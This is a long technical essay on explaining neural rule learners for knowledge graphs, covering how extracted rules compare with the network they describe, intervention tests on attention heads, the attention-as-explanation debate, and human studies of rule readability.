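Many extraction methods fit rules to a network's predictions and report how often the two agree on test data, without attempting a proof. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) does this for simple graph convolution (SGC), a graph neural network with no activation function between its layers. Cavalcante and Rocha use SGC to classify items in a graph, not to predict missing relations. On Cora, one of their datasets, the network assigns each of 2,708 scientific papers to one of seven topics, using the words in that paper and in papers up to two citation links away.

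Without activations, the score for each topic is a weighted sum over words. For each paper, the method starts with all the words that could affect the result and tries dropping them one at a time. It drops a word if the remaining ones would still secure the predicted topic in the worst case, where all the dropped words that favour the topic are deleted and all those that count against it stay. The median paper in Cora needs 32 of these words, counting a word again for each paper it appears in. This step has a proof, but it covers only the deletion of words, with the citation links fixed.

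The next step replaces particular neighbours with distances, so a condition might be "this word, one citation away, is part of the explanation". A decision tree with up to 12 questions learns to predict the network's choice of topic from these conditions, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. On Cora, 77 rules agreed with the network on 90.7% of test papers. An earlier method, LogicXGNN, agreed with it on 78.6% using 318 rules.

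The 90.7% doesn't measure how well someone could predict the network's choices from the papers and the 77 rules alone. To apply the rules to a new paper, one first has to compute its explanation, which requires the network's predicted topic. The method always drops words that don't favour this topic over any other, so the remaining words contain clues to the answer that the tree is supposed to predict. These clues may also account for part of the lead over LogicXGNN, whose rules were fitted to the network's features without these explanations.

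Even without this problem, agreement on a test set is evidence only about similar data. A rule that matches the network in 50 test cases out of 50 could still easily fail in 5% of similar cases, and the test puts no limit on how often it fails on a different knowledge base. A soundness proof rules out failure on every dataset. It also helps explain absurd rules. When a decision tree produces one, the tree may have misdescribed the network, but if "everything is a publication" is sound, the error must be in the network.

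Agreement also has advantages over soundness. It counts the predictions that the rules get wrong or miss, whereas a sound rule may explain very few of the network's predictions. Researchers can measure agreement for any network, including the ordinary R-GCNs for which no Datalog rule is sound.

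## Tests that change the model and watch its predictions

Soundness proofs and agreement scores compare rules with a model's predictions, but they don't show which parts of the model produce those predictions. Researchers can test this by changing one part and checking which predictions change. If a reasoning head applies the uncle rule, removing that head should eliminate the model's uncle predictions and leave unrelated ones unchanged. Tests like this are common on language models, but nobody seems to have published one on a model that learns rules from a knowledge base.

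### Writing down the expected changes

Suppose a model like TP-Reasoner makes two passes with three reasoning heads:

```
head 1   brother(x, y) ∧ mother(y, z) → uncle(x, z)
head 2   uncle(x, y) ∧ mother(y, z)   → great_uncle(x, z)
head 3   mother(x, y) ∧ mother(y, z)  → grandmother(x, z)
```

The facts are brother(carl, ann), mother(ann, dina) and mother(dina, eva). The model predicts that Carl is Dina's uncle and Eva's great-uncle, and that Ann is Eva's grandmother. If these rules describe the heads correctly, we should see the following:

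| Change | uncle(carl, dina) | great_uncle(carl, eva) | grandmother(ann, eva) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove head 1 | disappears | disappears | stays |
| Make head 1 conclude "godfather" | becomes godfather(carl, dina) | disappears | stays |
| Delete brother(carl, ann) | disappears | disappears | stays |
| Delete mother(ann, dina) | disappears | disappears | disappears |

It's important to write this table before running the test, because almost any change is easy to explain afterwards. Editing the conclusion is the most demanding test because it requires a particular new prediction to appear, whereas many kinds of damage can make a prediction disappear. Deleting a fact reveals least about head 1, because it affects every head that uses the fact.

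If the heads are exactly one-hot, the outcomes can be calculated in advance and the test adds little. But Chen and colleagues published no parameter values for TP-Reasoner, so readers can't check this. A deletion test could also show whether their program adds the two conditions, as the printed formula does. If it adds them with equal weight, it will still draw the false conclusion uncle(ann, dina) after brother(carl, ann) is deleted.

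A removal test also needs a comparison, since removing any part of a network may do some harm. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses the parameters of the language model Pythia 12B to identify the attention heads (modules that move information between words) that implement a given relation. Removing those heads lowered accuracy on questions about the relation by at least 32%, while removing random heads lowered it by at most 13%. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more closely matched comparison, removing the least relevant head in the same layer in place of each head being tested.

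One could score a test over many facts with the flip rate from *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026). That method divides inputs by whether a rule applies to them and counts how often switching off chosen neurons changes the model's behaviour. Switching off head 1 should give a flip rate close to 100% for pairs of people linked only by the uncle rule, and close to zero for unrelated predictions.

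### The closest tests on knowledge bases

Chen and colleagues read rules from two heads but didn't remove or edit either. De Jong and Sha moved a neural theorem prover's rule slots, but they did so before training. Johnson and colleagues changed every rule at once when they converted GLIDR's soft weights to definite rules, so the drop in accuracy can't be traced to any single rule.

Other researchers have tested models that don't learn rules by deleting facts. *eXpath* (2024) uses rules to select up to four facts that might explain a prediction, deletes them, retrains the model and measures how much worse the prediction becomes. It tests ComplEx, ConvE and TransE, which learn vectors for entities and relations. Retraining can change every vector in the model, which makes the result harder to interpret. *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) avoids retraining by removing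 the links on explanatory paths and running the same trained graph neural network again. The same test would be easy to run on Neural LP, which takes the facts as input whenever it answers a query.

These tests show whether certain facts matter to a prediction, but not whether the model combines them as the rule describes. *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that its rule-based explanations reflect regularities in a model's predictions and do not show causality.

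### When removing a head changes nothing

Suppose two heads have the uncle rule, each adds 0.6 to the score of uncle(carl, dina), and β is 0.5. The total is 1.2, and removing either head leaves 0.6, so the model still predicts the fact. Someone who removed one head at a time and looked only at the predictions would conclude that neither head mattered, although removing both would reduce the score to 0.

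Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, but it would be odd to say that neither broke it. Mueller adds that the effects of causes in neural networks often add up, so each cause can be detected. In the earlier example, removing one head halves the score, so recording scores as well as predictions would reveal that head's effect.

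Scores don't help in a model that takes a maximum, such as MMDRUM or the neural theorem prover. If two copies of a rule each score 0.6, removing one leaves the score at 0.6. If they score 0.6 and 0.55, removing the weaker one has no effect unless the stronger one has already been removed.

Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off. Each uncle head gives a score of 0.6 when it is the only head on, which shows that either is enough. Trying all combinations of 200 heads is impossible, but one can use a rule learner's printed list to decide which to group. One can remove all the heads with the same rule together, then all those with the same conclusion.

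### Different parameters, same predictions

In the first example, heads 1 and 2 reach great_uncle(carl, eva) in successive steps, and neither contains the whole rule. Another model could reach the same conclusion with head 3 and this rule:

```
brother(x, y) ∧ grandmother(y, z) → great_uncle(x, z)
```

One model computes (brother × mother) × mother, and the other computes the equal product brother × (mother × mother). Given only facts about brothers and mothers, the two models always agree about great-uncles, and deleting any of those facts affects both in the same way. To tell them apart, one could add the fact that Ben is Dina's uncle without recording whose brother he is. Only the first model would then infer that Ben is the great-uncle of Dina's child Eva.

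Some differences between parameters don't affect a model's predictions. TP-Reasoner adds up the outputs of its 200 heads, so reordering them leaves the list of rules the same, and head 160 in one training run needn't correspond to head 160 in another. If a head uses only its first condition, the relation selected for the second is irrelevant. And if a relation is symmetric, like "married to", its order switch can have any value because reversing the relation changes nothing.

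Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a very small network with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every part of the network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part, or 45,543 in total.

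Causal tests didn't single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas for XOR by searching for neurons that, when changed, had the same effect as changing the formulas' intermediate values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of gate interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

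XOR is an extreme case, because it has only four inputs and many explanations can fit them. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A rule learner should also have far fewer, since its design determines what each parameter can mean. But passing a causal test doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that would pass.

### The dispute over attention weights

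Neural LP's rules come from attention weights, and researchers in natural language processing have argued for years about whether such weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. The model then averages these vectors, weighted by attention, and uses the result to make its prediction.

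If the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages about 0 when they are unrelated. On the text classification datasets, average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for BiLSTMs and from 0.65 to 0.81 for simpler models that process each word separately.

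Different attention weights should also lead to different predictions, but often they didn't. One model scored a negative film review 0.01, with high attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found very different weights, emphasising "was" instead, that produced the same score.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

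Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every word equal weight. F1 on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights there proves little. F1 for identifying diabetes from hospital records fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the alternative weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. To test whether these weights were as informative as the originals, they fixed them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network had an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. But on a task about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

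Later results suggest that the answer depends more on the model and the task. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports that very different attention greatly reduced accuracy when the rest of the model came from the original, but not when the whole model was trained from scratch. It also reports that attention corresponds more closely to the importance of a network's intermediate vectors than to that of the input words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that this kind of training failed to produce alternative attention for question answering or sentence inference.

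### How far the dispute applies to Neural LP

In a BiLSTM, each word's vector also contains information about other words, so the weight on "waste" isn't a weight on that word alone. Neural LP doesn't have this problem, because its weights apply to relation matrices that Yang and colleagues build directly from the facts.

The objection about separating weights from their network is also weaker here, because Neural LP's weights are fixed for each relation it predicts once training ends. *Logical Entity Representation in Knowledge-Graphs for Differentiable Rule Learning* (2023) replaces the networks that generate DRUM's weights with freely adjustable numbers, which changed scores on Family, UMLS and Kinship by between −0.01 and +0.02. Editing the weights directly is therefore a reasonable test of these models.

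One still has to decide how to remove a relation. In the earlier Neural LP example, Carl's score as Dina's uncle was 0.46, and the first step put 0.6 of its weight on mother and 0.4 on the reversed niece relation. Setting the mother weight to 0 lowers his score to 0.10. If the remaining weight is then scaled up to 1, as softmax would do, his score is 0.25. With β at 0.2, the prediction remains only if the weight is rescaled.

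Different weights can produce the same scores here too. If a knowledge base records every parent fact again as a reversed child fact, the matrix for parent is identical to the matrix for child read in reverse. Splitting the weight between them 0.9 to 0.1 then gives the same scores as 0.1 to 0.9, although the printed confidences are very different. A rule with a large weight can also have little effect, because Neural LP counts paths and the rule may match few of them. Identifying which rules mattered therefore requires the facts as well as the weights.

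### Studies of transformers that do logic

The most detailed work on how networks carry out logical steps is on transformers, the design behind today's language models, not on knowledge base rule learners. In the two deduction studies below, the model is given the rules in its input text, so the studies examine how it applies them.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. In each problem, the model receives five rules such as A → B and B → C, in random order, and must decide whether another rule, such as A → F, follows. It writes out the chain before answering. It learned the task almost perfectly from 3,072 examples.

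An attention head computes three vectors at each position. The query and key determine which positions match, and the value is what the head copies. Maltoni and Ferrara approximately reversed these calculations, keeping only the strongest components, to find out which letter each vector represented. When the model completes "A →", the query contains A and matches a key containing A in the list of rules, and the head copies the value B. In 4,096 new examples, 99.2% of the attention at this step went to the expected position. The expected letter had an average rank of 1.006 in the queries, 1.040 in the keys and 1.000 in the values.

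The figures are impressive, but Maltoni and Ferrara describe their methods as passive, and they didn't change any of the vectors. One could replace the value B with C and check whether the model writes C. The analysis also covers only successful models, and only about a fifth of training runs succeeded within 250 epochs. An earlier version of the task still shows why inspection is useful. A model trained to answer without writing the chain had learned to count the distinct letters, because the negative examples always contained one more.

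Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) did intervene on existing language models in *A Implies B*. In a typical problem, the model is given the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", told whether A, B and D are true, and asked about C. The researchers also ran each problem with a question about E instead. They copied the output of individual attention heads from one run to the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two possible first words of its proof.

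In Gemma-2-9B, which wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time, this method identified 13 important heads of four types, which find the relevant rule, move information about it, process the facts and choose the answer. When only these heads kept their normal activity and all the others had the activity from the changed question, the model retained 94% of its preference for the right word. With no heads kept normal, the figure was −100%, a complete switch to the other answer. It was −97% when only the rule-finding heads were left out of the 13, −40% without the heads that move information, 17% without those that process facts and −111% without those that choose the answer. Because Hong and colleagues left out whole groups, heads that do the same job within a group couldn't hide the group's effect.

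The researchers also swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged but should disrupt heads that find a rule by its position. When they copied only the keys from the swapped version, the rule-finding heads had the largest effects, as predicted. The results for Gemma-2-9B come from short problems with "or", and the analysis mostly covers where heads attend, not what their vectors contain. The 94% result also doesn't rule out another set of heads that would do as well.

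*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from GPT-2 small, an older language model. The rules predict when a feature, a pattern in an attention head's output, becomes active. One feature responds to "://" followed later by "com", as in a web address. But the word "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature, so a description that mentions only "://" and "com" is incomplete.

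To test such exceptions, Friedman and colleagues added the suppressing word to the start of texts that normally activate a feature. Average activation fell, and it fell further as they added more copies, up to four. They ran this test only on the first layer and measured feature activations, not the model's final predictions. It's unclear how common the exceptions are, since the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority.

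Neural LP without rescaling can't have exceptions of this kind, because its weights are positive and don't depend on the facts. If adding a fact ever lowered a score, the program would not be doing the calculation its printed rules describe.

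## Whether people can read and judge the rules

Someone with a list of extracted rules has to understand each rule, judge whether it is sensible, and survey the whole list. The rule that people live where their employer has its headquarters is easy to understand and a little harder to judge, but it is not much help in a list with six million other rules. Few human studies have used rules from neural rule learners, and much of the evidence therefore concerns rules from other programs.

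### Understanding one rule

One way to test whether people understand a rule is to have them apply it to new cases. In 1988 Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed a demanding version of this test, in which a system's explanation should help people do better than studying the examples alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with the first experiment to pass it, in 2018. Their participants couldn't reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply a definition that a rule learner had written in logic.

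Explanations can also do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) used learned rules to teach people a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses. Short rules that were easy to carry out improved people's play, but rules that required too much searching made people play significantly worse than those who had learned without help. One useful shortcut was the pair, which is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. Looking for a move that leaves the player two pairs and the opponent none is easier than working through every reply. Similarly, using the word "uncle" in a rule about great-uncles saves the reader from tracing the siblings.

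Longer rules tend to be harder to use. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) describes a 2011 study in which people working with larger models gave fewer right answers, took longer and felt less confident. The sound explanations of graph neural networks may therefore be hard to use, since they averaged 11 conditions on LUBM.

### Relations without readable names

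Even a short rule is hard to read if its relations have no meaningful names, like the numbered Kinship relations in TP-Reasoner's printed rules. Rule learners that invent their own relations create the same problem:

```
inv(x, y) ∧ inv(y, z) → grandparent(x, z)
mother(x, y) → inv(x, y)
father(x, y) → inv(x, y)
```

Here it's easy to see that "inv" means "parent". In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to name such relations. Given only a grandparent rule, six of the seven suggested "parent". On a larger set of family rules, three models named every relation correctly and one missed a single name, but Llama 3.2 3B named only two correctly and the two Falcon models named none. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

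The rules about chemical structures had 24 missing names, and Gentili and colleagues couldn't tell whether the suggested names were meaningful. They had 14 people score the names for most of the other rules, but left out the chemistry names because only an expert could have judged them.

A better language model might not be able to name the relations in Kinship either, because a rule like Rel16(a, b) ∧ Rel15(c, b) → Rel21(a, c) contains no English words, while the grandparent rule still has one that reveals the answer. The real kinship terms wouldn't help most readers, since a term like Agngiya is only informative to someone who knows the Alyawarra system.

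Freebase relations do have names, but they look like this:

```
/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team
```

The three parts are a subject area, a type and a label. Some relation names are even longer. Freebase stores a fact with several participants, such as a player, a team and a set of passing statistics, as a single record. FB15k-237 and some other versions of Freebase replace each record with direct links between pairs of participants, and name each link by joining two three-part names. The link from the Dallas Cowboys to their quarterback Tony Romo has a name with six parts.

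### Rules in plain English

*Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) used language models to turn rules like these into English sentences. AMIE had mined the rules from two large versions of Freebase, and each rule had at most two conditions. Three annotators with experience of formal logic rated the sentences for 100 rules from 1 to 5 on correctness (whether a sentence included every part of the rule in the right logical relationship) and clarity (how easily and naturally it read).

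| Language model | Prompt | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | basic | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | with entity types | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | with types and reasoning steps | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | with types and reasoning steps | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | with types and reasoning steps | 4.67 | 4.70 |

The entity types specified what each variable could stand for, such as a sports championship. The reasoning steps, which Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) describe in an earlier paper also called *Rule2Text*, required the model to interpret each condition before writing the sentence. Joined labels were hard for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the basic prompt, which scored only 3.63 for correctness on rules containing them. Gemini scored 4.63 on those rules, almost the same as its overall average.

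These good results come from favourable conditions. The 100 rules were those that accounted for the largest shares of the known facts about their relations, and the annotators already knew how to read logic. The study therefore doesn't show how well a newcomer to logic would understand the sentences.

It also gives little evidence on whether a language model could replace the annotators. Gemini's own correctness ratings ranked the sentences in roughly the same order as the annotators' ratings (a Spearman correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). But *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be careful with such ratings. The researchers taught people to find faults in electrical circuits by choosing the most informative test, then gave them 15 problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. Language models rated explanations written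 by other language models above hand-crafted ones, yet people who received the machine-written explanations did no better than people who received none. Short explanations by experts helped only participants who had started with higher scores.

A fluent sentence can also hide a rule's flaws. Gemini turned one rule into "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range", which sounds like a general truth. But AMIE was set to accept any rule that was right at least 10% of the time, and a sentence for one of the weakest could sound just as certain.

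The sentence can also change a rule's scope. In a separate test, Gemini had to infer the entity types from three examples of each rule. All three examples for one rule about sports competitions involved tennis, so Gemini inferred that the rule was about tennis players, although it covered professional athletes in general.

In rare cases, Gemini noted that a rule was probably flawed. Such notes help someone who wants true rules, but someone inspecting a network needs to know about the flawed rules too. Even a perfect paraphrase keeps any mismatch between the rule and the network, such as the number of contacts missing from DRUM's flu rule.

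### Judging whether a rule is sensible

The DRUM paper includes a small human assessment of learned rules. Sadeghian and colleagues gave two computer science students lists of rules from Neural LP and DRUM for the Family dataset, without telling them which system produced which list. The students read each list from highest to lowest confidence and marked the first rule they thought was wrong. The table gives the number of correct rules before that one.

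| Relation | Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| father | 2 | 5 |
| sister | 3 | 10 |
| uncle | 6 | 6 |

DRUM did better on two relations and tied on the third, which is encouraging but weak evidence. The paper gives one number for each list, so we can't tell whether the students agreed. The score also depends only on where the first mistake comes, so a list with one bad rule in third place scores the same as a list that is all wrong from third place on.

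What counts as a mistake isn't obvious either. One of DRUM's top three rules for brother, which wasn't among the relations in the students' assessment, is:

```
nephew(x, y) ∧ nephew(z, y) → brother(x, z)
```

Two nephews of the same person may be cousins rather than brothers, which Sadeghian and colleagues don't mention. A judge would accept the rule only if they allowed exceptions.

Lv, Cao and colleagues ran a much larger study in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (2021). Most of their entities came from FB15k-237, but their relations came from Wikidata, whose relation names are easier to read. They collected 15,458 rules that AnyBURL mined with a confidence of at least 0.01, and up to ten real examples of each. Ten people rated each of the 102,694 examples as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and a rule's score was the average over its examples.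 In a preliminary sample of 500 of these rules, the average score was only 0.22.

Some low-scoring rules predict real facts by coincidence:

```
producer(x, y) ∧ spouse(y, z) → cast_member(x, z)
```

This rule correctly predicts that Julie Andrews was in *Victor/Victoria* from the fact that her husband, Blake Edwards, produced it. The raters gave the rule 0, since being married to a producer isn't a reason to be in the cast. In another case, a model correctly predicted that the actor Chuck Connors had died of natural causes, using a path through Los Angeles. Many people in the data were born and died there, and natural causes are the most common manner of death, so the path gives the right answer without explaining it.

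Lv and colleagues then used the ratings to score whole systems. For each test fact, they took the system's best path to the right answer and gave that path its rule's score. RuleGuider, one of these systems, learns to walk through the graph and is rewarded for following AnyBURL's rules. All figures below are percentages.

| System | Test facts with a path | Average score of those paths | Overall score |
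|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| AnyBURL | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| RuleGuider (best version) | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| Best-rated path available | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

Neural LP's rules look excellent if judged only by the paths they provide, but they provide a path for only a tenth of the facts. This agrees with the finding that its extracted rules account for a small share of its predictions. A paper that printed only the best of these rules would be very misleading. As the last row shows, the data contain no fully reasonable path for many facts, so better rules could not solve the whole problem.

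A rule's confidence is a poor substitute for human ratings. Lv and colleagues checked the overall scores by having people judge 300 paths from each system directly. Scores based on the rule ratings differed from these direct judgments by 1.8 points on average, while scores based on mined rules' confidences differed by 12 to 19 points.

Human ratings have their own weaknesses. The raters saw only examples in which the rule had reached a true fact. Their ratings also weren't entirely consistent. The inference that someone plays the guitar because she is a guitarist and guitarists use guitars scored 1 for Sheryl Crow but 0.5 for Carly Simon.

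People may also accept a rule for reasons that have little to do with its truth. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible, telling them not to check the facts. Across five experiments, they collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people. They found no strong preference for shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in two of the four subject areas. These are two learned rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms:

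```
foul odour → poisonous

white veil ∧ close gills ∧ no bruises ∧ one ring ∧ silky stalk above the ring → poisonous
```

In the data, the short rule covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and the long one 2,192, and neither covers any edible ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues find rules like the long one more convincing because they don't rely on a single feature. Extra conditions can therefore make a rule harder to use without making it less believable, though none of this tests whether a rule describes a network.

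### Surveying the whole list

AnyBURL produces more rules in an hour than anyone could read. The counts that Eiter and colleagues report imply about six million rules for FB15k-237. AnyBURL produced roughly 30 million even for Nations, a dataset with only 14 countries and 1,592 training facts. At one minute per rule, reading the FB15k-237 list would take about 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work.

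Most of these rules add little to prediction accuracy, as on WN18RR. The table shows the MRR after Eiter and colleagues kept only the rules that got the most training facts right.

| Dataset | All rules | Top 10% | Top 1% | About 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.295 | 0.200 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.566 | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.461 |
| CoDEx-M | 0.320 | 0.318 | 0.311 | 0.265 |

CoDEx-M is a dataset of general knowledge from Wikidata and Wikipedia. The smallest set for FB15k-237 has 5,338 rules, which would take 89 hours to read. A small team could do that, but a set this small loses a lot of accuracy, partly because rules for common relations take up most of it. When Eiter and colleagues gave each relation its own share of the rules, a set of about the same size reached 0.258.

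Keeping the most reliable rules instead works badly here too. On FB15k-237, the 1% of rules with the highest standard confidence had an MRR of only 0.106, so someone who reads only those rules will see accurate statements that contribute little to the predictions.

Pruning AnyBURL's rules produces a smaller model, which the shorter list describes exactly, whereas pruning a list extracted from a neural network doesn't change the network. A sound list stays sound after pruning, but it may explain fewer of the network's predictions. A reader who only wants to check one prediction can read just the rules that support it, but those rules won't show what the model would do in other cases.

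### Exact rules and short ones

A reader may have to choose between an exact rule and a short one. Suppose a DRUM model gives a weight of 0.4 to the rule that people catch diseases from their contacts, and predicts a diagnosis when the score is above 1. Since the model adds up matches, it needs three infected contacts. The short rule and the exact one are:

```
contact(x, y) ∧ diagnose(y, z) → diagnose(x, z)

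contact(x, y₁) ∧ diagnose(y₁, z) ∧
contact(x, y₂) ∧ diagnose(y₂, z) ∧
contact(x, y₃) ∧ diagnose(y₃, z) ∧
y₁ ≠ y₂ ∧ y₁ ≠ y₃ ∧ y₂ ≠ y₃ → diagnose(x, z)
```

If the model required ten contacts, the exact rule would have 20 conditions and 45 inequalities. Some of this length comes from the notation, since the English phrase "at least ten contacts with the disease" is exact and short. But such a phrase doesn't help much when different rules contribute to the same score. The uncle example had only five weighted rules but needed nine exact ones, and no simple phrase covers all nine.

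The short rule is useful because it shows which relations matter, and because a doctor can remember it and dispute it. A film expert can see that the producer's-spouse rule is a coincidence without knowing how many matches the model requires. The game experiment suggests that an explanation too complicated to use can be worse than none. The short rule may also be nearly right in practice. In a school with a flu outbreak, almost everyone who has met one patient may have met three, so the two rules would usually give the same answer.

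That agreement might not hold elsewhere. In a village where most people have met only one patient, the short rule would predict many diagnoses that the model doesn't. It also gives the wrong answer when a record changes. If one of Alice's three infected contacts turns out to be a clerical error, the short rule still predicts her diagnosis, but the model no longer does. People often consult an explanation to find out how such a change would affect a prediction, so the short rule needs at least a note that one contact is not enough.

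Researchers could compare the short rules with the exact ones by giving each set to a different group of people and asking both groups to predict what the model will do with new facts. Nobody seems to have done this with a neural rule learner.
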